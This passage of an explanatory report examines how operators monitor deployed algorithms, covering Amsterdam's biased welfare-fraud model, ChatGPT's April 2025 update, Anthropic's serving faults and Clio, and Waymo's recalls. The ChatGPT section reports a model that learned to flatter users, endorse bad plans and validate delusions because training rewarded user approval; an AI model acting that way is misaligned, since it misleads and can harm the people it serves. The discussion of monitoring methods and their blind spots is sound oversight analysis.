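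The same calculation shows why a ratio such as "22% more likely" is not enough to tell whether a difference could be chance. Suppose the pilot had 800 women and 800 men. If the model wrongly flagged 22% of the women and 18% of the men, the gap would be 4 points, plus or minus 3.9, which is just distinguishable from chance. If it wrongly flagged 11% and 9%, the ratio would be the same, but the gap would be 2 points, plus or minus 2.9, which could be chance.

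Some measures use even less data. The false discovery rate counts only flagged people, so if the model flags 80 of 400 people in each group, the comparison uses 80 people from each. If the rates were 50% and 60%, the interval around the 10-point difference would be about 15 points either way.

Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that even if reweighting removed the bias against migrants as a whole, the model might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postal codes. Dividing 1,600 applicants by sex, migration background and ten districts would give 40 groups averaging 40 people each. The table shows that an operator could easily miss a 10-point gap in groups that small.

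Checking many groups also produces false alarms. The reporters' data covered eight demographic comparisons, including sex, citizenship, parenthood and three age limits. If a model were perfectly fair and the comparisons were independent, eight tests at the 95% level would produce at least one false alarm about 34% of the time. Applying all four measures to each comparison would raise that chance to about 81%. The true figures are lower because the tests overlap; for example, everyone under 30 is also under 40.

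A common remedy is to widen the intervals. For eight comparisons, using 2.7 standard errors instead of 2 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%. With 400 people in each group, the margin would then be about 8 points, still smaller than the 10-point gap. But wider intervals hide more real gaps, and here a missed gap leaves one group facing more wrongful investigations. A better plan is to choose a few main comparisons before launch, still check the others, and retest any surprising gap on the next batch of applicants. Checking only the main comparisons would be a mistake, as the city's failure to check parents shows.

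A dashboard should therefore show, beside each gap, the number of people in each group, how many of them the model wrongly flagged, and the interval. In the example above, the entry would be "women 176 of 800, men 144 of 800, gap 4 points, interval 0 to 8". The operator also needs the same gap for caseworkers, at least one other fairness measure, and the number of comparisons tested.

### The decision to stop

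In late November 2023, Groot Wassink told the city council that he had decided to end the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the autumn of 2024.

The city's own publications give a more favourable picture. The project overview on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, says that the pilot "yielded positive results" on the chosen measures and that the council's concerns led to its end. That account is hard to accept given Groot Wassink's statement. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still says that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally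 on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those claims predate the pilot, and a resident who read only the register would not learn that the pilot contradicted them.

Shutting a system down is the most drastic way to control it, and the effect depends on what replaces it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the end of Amsterdam's pilot "a decision to go back to the analog process", in which caseworkers choose whom to investigate. The city's own test had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model was biased against in the pilot. Ending the pilot removed the extra investigations, but it is unknown whether it made the errors any fairer.

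De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing. If the pilot's 1,600 applications came in over three months, a year would bring about 6,400 and halve the width of the intervals, enough to distinguish even the example's 2-point gap from chance. But a live test would expose thousands more applicants to a model the city already suspected of bias. The city could have returned to its earlier method, in which staff reviewed the flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants. If it had repeated that test on new applications in early 2023, it might have found the reversal before the pilot began.

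### Whether the city should have built it

Amsterdam's monitoring arguably worked, because the city measured its model's errors by group, opened the results to outsiders and stopped using the model within months. Other agencies have done far less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct.

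City staff first presented the plan in the autumn of 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. Its members persuaded the developers to use fewer characteristics and to drop age, but they still opposed running the experiment at all. In March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. They argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications are fraudulent. The city went ahead, and committee members learned of the pilot only in the month planned for its launch.

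The first reading is right that the city detected the problem and had the authority to act. But the Participation Council's objection doesn't depend on how errors are distributed among groups. A model with equal error rates across groups would still have scored every applicant to find a small minority, and no chart of group errors could show whether that was justified. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply.

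The dispute continues nationally. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks government systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by governments and urged them to stop using such systems immediately (van Trigt, 2026).

### What Amsterdam has done since

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in March 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

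Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter from Groot Wassink to the council in mid-2024, describes other steps. A second person checks every decision on an application, and the city has added a yearly measure of how many people feel that staff treated them properly. Groot Wassink concedes that this measure gives no insight into discrimination. Complaints reveal little about it either. The city received 301 complaints about treatment from 2021 to 2023 but did not sort them further, and since 2020 only four had the word "discrimination" in their subject description. An applicant can't see how often the city investigates other people, so complaints are unlikely to expose a gap like the one in the pilot.

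The most useful step in the letter is a planned pilot that adds random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Suppose random checks find errors in 5% of cases in each of two groups, while staff acting on suspicion check 6% of one group and 12% of the other. Error rates could not then explain why staff check the second group twice as often. With 400 random checks in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the two error rates would be about 3 percentage points. The drawback is that the city would investigate people whom nobody suspects. As of December 2026, the city does not appear to have published any results.

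## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: good ratings and worse answers

Amsterdam's staff could re-examine an application to see whether the model had been right to flag it. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot can't check most conversations this way, because people ask about almost anything and seldom report how things turned out. Developers therefore rely partly on whether users like the answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in a trial, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas.

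OpenAI, the operator of ChatGPT, trains the model, writes its standing instructions and decides which version people get. The people who chat with ChatGPT are both the front-line users and the people its answers help or harm.

### A new training signal

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

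OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model seeking human approval with answers that look preferable but aren't better.

A simplified calculation shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the user-rating signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

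| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

After the weight moves by 0.2 once, the honest reply still scores higher. A second change of the same size makes the flattering reply score higher, and training then favours flattery. An engineer who tested each change separately would have approved both.

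### Why the tests looked good

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which tested the new model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests, mostly for harm that malicious users could cause with the model. Experienced staff chatted with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test.

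The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the model. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to launch the update on the basis of the favourable figures despite these concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

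Press reports describe a clearer warning than OpenAI does. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, people noticed something that the measurements had missed, but OpenAI followed the measurements.

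### What an A/B test can show

In an A/B test, a computer randomly gives some users version A and others version B. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in their behaviour larger than chance would produce must come from the version. The falls clinic and the sepsis hospitals struggled to make this comparison. But an A/B test shows a version's effect only on what the operator measures, and OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

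Suppose users rate 1,000 answers from each version. For each version, 900 of the answers are to ordinary questions, and users give 70% of those a thumbs-up. The other 100 respond to a user who proposes a bad plan, such as putting all their savings into a friend's company. Users give a thumbs-up to 40% of the answers that challenge the plan and 90% of those that endorse it.

| | Old version | New version |
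|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up on ordinary questions | 630 | 630 |
| Bad plans challenged | 80 | 20 |
| Bad plans endorsed | 20 | 80 |
| Thumbs-up on bad plans | 32 + 18 = 50 | 8 + 72 = 80 |
| Overall approval | 68% | 71% |

Approval rises by 3 points, but the model endorses four times as many bad plans. A larger test would only make the operator more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 10,000 ratings per version, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.65 points, so the 3-point gain would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

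A user who clicks thumbs-up for the savings plan has not yet lost any money, and may never connect a later loss with the chat. Return visits are also a weak measure, since people may come back daily because the answers are useful or because they enjoy the flattery. The A/B test was a poor check on this update because user ratings had helped train the model, so a model that had learned to get more thumbs-up would also get more of them in the test.

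A direct measure would have needed far less data. Reviewers who read only 100 conversations about bad plans from each version would see the rate of endorsement rise from 20% to 80%, with a standard error of about 6 points. But operators would have to know in advance to count endorsements of bad plans.

### Rolling the update back

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Many users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and supporting delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended.

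Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

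An operator can roll back an update before finding the cause of the problem. OpenAI was still investigating how its changes had interacted when it published its second account on 2 May. But the operator must have kept the earlier version in working order, and loses whatever the update improved. A rollback also can't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed. The earlier version may even have the same fault in a milder form. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, had problems with sycophancy too.

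OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Releasing the update to 1% of them first would have exposed only about 5 million people at first. But a gradual release limits harm only if the operator tracks a measure that reveals the fault, and OpenAI had already tried the model on a small group without noticing the fault.

### What OpenAI changed and now measures

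In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. It also promised to block launches over problems in areas such as deception and personality, even when A/B tests look good. This last promise matters most because it lets testers' judgement carry some weight even when the metrics are good.

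Reward signals have had other odd effects since then. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in other responses. The habit was harmless, but the method used to trace it is useful. Engineers broke down the mentions by personality setting and quickly saw where to look.

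Since 2026 OpenAI has also used a method it calls deployment simulation, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Software removes identifying details from recent conversations, and engineers delete the old model's last reply from each one. The new model writes a replacement, and automated graders check it for undesirable behaviour. After release, the company makes the same measurements on real traffic and compares them with the forecast from the simulation. Nobody has to receive the new model's answers during the test, as when hospitals run a sepsis model silently.

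OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also simulates only one reply, so it could miss a harm that builds up over weeks of chatting. People may also start asking a new model for different things.

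The company publishes results from harder tests with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on difficult examples drawn from real use and built around cases that earlier models handled badly. Readers can use the scores to compare models, but OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It says it continues to monitor the same categories after launch. Outsiders can't easily check that monitoring because, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog, private conversations generally stay with the companies that hold them.

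### Estimates of distress and emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) does describe ordinary use. It estimates how many people show possible signs of serious distress or heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The last column of the table applies these estimates to 800 million weekly users, a figure that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported, according to Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis*.

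| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

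When real cases are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as with Amsterdam's welfare applications, and here they would inflate the estimate. Suppose 500 people in a million show real signs of a crisis. A detector finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, about 1,000 people. Unless the operator corrects for these mistakes, it will report a rate of 0.14% when the true rate is 0.05%. If engineers then halve the false alarms, the reported rate will fall to 0.09%, a drop of more than a third, even though nobody's mental health has changed. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false positives to find more real cases, and that its figures may change materially as its methods do.

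OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses in real use by 65% for conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not publish the underlying rates, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI's own guidelines define a satisfactory response, and clinicians who judged responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

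Even perfect counts of users in distress would not measure ChatGPT's effect on them, because many would have been distressed without it and some may have found help through it. To measure that effect, OpenAI would need a comparison group and outcomes from outside the chat. Some evidence about those outcomes is emerging through the courts. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a court has combined several mental-health cases over ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. By then, the company had more than 900 million weekly users and was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It still publishes regular data on what people use ChatGPT for, but as of December 2026 it does not appear to have updated its estimates of distress.

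### Three faults in Claude

Answers can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. In August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, began reporting worse responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the model.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Short conversations went to servers set up for very long ones | Fix from 4 September, completed on Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September |
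| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The system sometimes discarded the most likely next word | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

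The share of requests affected and the share of people affected can differ this much because people send many requests. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of reaching the wrong server, a person who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of this happening at least once. In practice, a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some people got a long run of bad responses while others noticed nothing. An operator needs to chart both shares and the number of people with repeated failures.

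Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and a fault that affects few requests barely changes an average. Suppose Claude normally solves 80% of a set of programming tasks, but 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate falls only to 79.8%. If 16% are misrouted, it falls to 76.8%, which is still hard to distinguish from chance in a test of 1,000 tasks. If engineers ran 100 tasks on each type of server, the 20-point gap would stand out. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

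Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The reports they had were contradictory because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic. OpenAI could roll back one recent update after a weekend, whereas Anthropic first had to work out which of many changes to reverse.

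Similar trouble returned in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users preferred better answers, and it reversed the decision on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
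- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The second change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. The company now plans to have more employees use the exact version the public gets, to test every change to the standing instructions on a broad set of tasks, and to release risky changes gradually. It says users' feedback and reproducible examples allowed it to find the faults.

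### Summarising conversations without reading them

Complaints depend on people noticing a problem, and few of those who received flattery in April 2025 would have had reason to object. Conversations contain much more evidence, and participants in NIST's workshops thought that organisations made too little use of such data. Anthropic built a system called Clio to study conversations in groups without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

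1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, leaving out private details. If a tenant asks for help with a letter about mould in a named street, the answer to "What is the task?" might be "write a complaint to a landlord".
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then groups the answers. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
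3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short summary, again without private details. A further check removes any summary that still contains them.
5. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, and analysts explore them on a map. They might start from "writing assistance" and work down to "complaints to landlords", but they can't open the tenant's letter.

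In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic has used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. The accounts stood out as a group because their requests were nearly identical, although no single conversation broke the rules.

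For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts and read flagged conversations. The promise that nobody reads the chats therefore applies to research on general use, not to enforcement.

Clio could have helped with a case like ChatGPT's if someone had used it to check the right behaviour, such as whether the assistant ever disagreed with the user. If, for example, the share of conversations with some disagreement fell from 12% to 6% in the week after an update, an operator would know that behaviour had changed and could ask expert testers to investigate. Topics alone would not reveal the change, since people would still be asking about the same things.

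By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights. That month it reported on a pilot in which three outside research teams each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a badly worded question can produce misleading groups, and the error is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic removed the results of one question from the Oxford team's data for this reason.

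Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds that the system tends to exaggerate problems. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even when there was none. It can label ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy", which would be a serious defect in a sycophancy monitor. The 94% accuracy applies only to topics, so it doesn't show that the system judges behaviour reliably. Anthropic advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option, and to measure how common a problem is with a separate classifier that sorts conversations into fixed categories.

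Privacy protections also remove detail. The minimum group size that protects individuals also hides a single case of extreme misuse, or a few people whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged. A lower minimum would reveal more of these cases but make individuals easier to identify. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London could not identify any users from the data Anthropic released in the pilot. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats and found that its protections are not a formal guarantee.

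Clio also can't establish what users intend. A request for a persuasive letter in a landlord's name looks the same whether it comes from the landlord or a fraudster. Clio can't track what happens after people close the chat, either. If the tenant sends their letter, the landlord may repair the wall or start an eviction, and the record will be identical. Tamkin and colleagues recommend combining the system with user surveys and studies of real-world effects, through which operators could ask the tenant a month later what happened.

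## Waymo's robotaxis: rare events and outside reports

A robotaxi company has a detailed record of every crash, whereas a chatbot's developer seldom learns what people did with an answer. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen US cities and has a very good crash record. But in 2025 and 2026 its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Crash statistics include these events only if the car hits something.

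Waymo operates the fleet and owns every car, so it can update, restrict or stop them all. The cars have no drivers. Remote assistance agents, who answer questions the cars send about the road ahead, are the nearest equivalent to front-line users.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo reports on its safety data hub that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

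| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, 841 fewer than human drivers would have had at the rate in the table. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

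Waymo has to construct the human rate it uses as a baseline. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe the method, which starts from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Roughly 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%, so the correction accounts for only a small part of the reduction.

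Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. If robotaxis do three quarters of their driving in the centre, they should be compared with a human rate of 5. A robotaxi fleet with 2 crashes per million miles would then have a crash rate 60% below the human rate, compared with only 33% below it without the adjustment. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

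### An independent check, and what the comparison leaves out

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its researchers read the reports that robotaxi companies filed from 2021 to 2024 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. They kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this left 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

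The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were so few crashes that chance could explain the difference. For San Francisco, Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash, but they give very different impressions.

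The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo did no driverless driving on freeways in those years, although human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes there. Robotaxis also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers the second point well, replying that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82% too. Waymo's own comparison excludes freeways for both its cars and human drivers, so it is fair for city streets but provides no evidence about freeways.

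Robotaxis can also do harm without crashing. Hawkins, writing for The Verge, cites a report that a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Companies have to report collisions to NHTSA, but such delays rarely appear in the data.

The IIHS is more worried about the data than about Waymo's driving. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. Even for Waymo, the researchers had to judge hundreds of crash descriptions by hand. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

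### How many miles it takes to show that an event is rare

Suppose an event happens at a constant rate of r per mile, and each occurrence is independent of the others. The chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing that a rate is below one per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without an event. If events do occur, it takes longer:

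| Events observed in n miles | 95% upper bound | Miles needed to show a rate below one per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 million |

US drivers average roughly one death per 100 million miles. Waymo doesn't yet publish a comparison for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles. Even a record with no deaths over 271.3 million miles would show only that the rate was below 1.1 per 100 million.

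The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries, because they are more common among human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and its figures imply that it had 3. With 3 events, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 0.029 per million miles, which is 86% below the human rate.

A new software version has driven far fewer miles. Suppose the fleet drives 5 million miles a week and uses each version for four weeks. With no deaths in those 20 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, about 15 times the human average. Collecting 300 million miles on one version would take more than a year. Waymo therefore combines all versions in its published results and relies on tests before release to judge each new one.

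Combining versions makes a recent fault hard to see. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles, it would cause about 7 extra crashes, and the reduction on Waymo's page would fall from 82.1% to 81.5%. A fault confined to one situation could be even harder to see. Front-to-rear collisions account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the reduction for these is 48%, compared with 96% at intersections. An operator needs separate figures for each version and situation, and a count of dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash.

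### School buses in Austin

In US states such as Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo released new driving software on 20 August 2025 and had deployed it widely by mid-September. Afterwards, some cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while its signals were still active.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements, so it sometimes wrongly calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way. The feature then moved the car forward, a behaviour it had not caused before the change.

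Waymo's own monitoring picked up an event on 22 September, which the company later identified as the first. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause. Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October, 38 days after the first event, and the last car received it on 17 November.

Outsiders had noticed too. In September an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a school bus, and in October NHTSA opened an investigation in response to a media report, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The evidence in Austin was more systematic because the school district's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. In November the district sent a letter listing 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety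 Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes one in which the car went by moments after a student had crossed.

Waymo linked only 12 traffic citations to the fault. The counts probably differ because the district counted every pass it recorded, while Waymo counted only citations it attributed to one software problem. An operator should keep both counts, since a pass endangers children whatever its cause.

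The bus cameras are especially useful because they don't depend on the car's own perception. If a car's software fails to recognise the flashing lights, the car may drive past and record nothing unusual, but the bus will still have a picture of it.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and these cars didn't need to go to a garage because they all already had the fix. But Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one case on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past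 the extended stop arms.

The December fix could not have prevented that mistake, because the software had stopped the car correctly and a person then gave it wrong information. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had looked at how often human drivers do this. The comparison is relevant to impact, but it doesn't excuse a fault that an operator can correct in every car at once.

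In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

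NHTSA's finding shows that the problem continued after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced it. For example, if the cars passed stopped buses 20 times in the 9 weeks before the fix and 30 times in the 30 school weeks after it, most of the passes would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 1. A sound comparison also requires the number of stopped buses the cars encountered in each period. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo appears to have published that number, and NHTSA has withheld its total count of incidents.

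### Closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars get information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

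In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began installing an update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and finished the update on 29 June.

These 13 entries happened on only three days. The formula for rare events assumes that events are independent, but robotaxis run the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, every car that reaches it may do the same. Thirteen entries at a few closures are therefore weaker evidence about the overall rate than 13 at different places. Likewise, a million freeway miles without an entry prove little if the cars met few closures. An operator should chart the share of closures that at least one car entered.

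The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three appear to involve the cars that entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, although *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates that event to 5 November. In a separate incident that week, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

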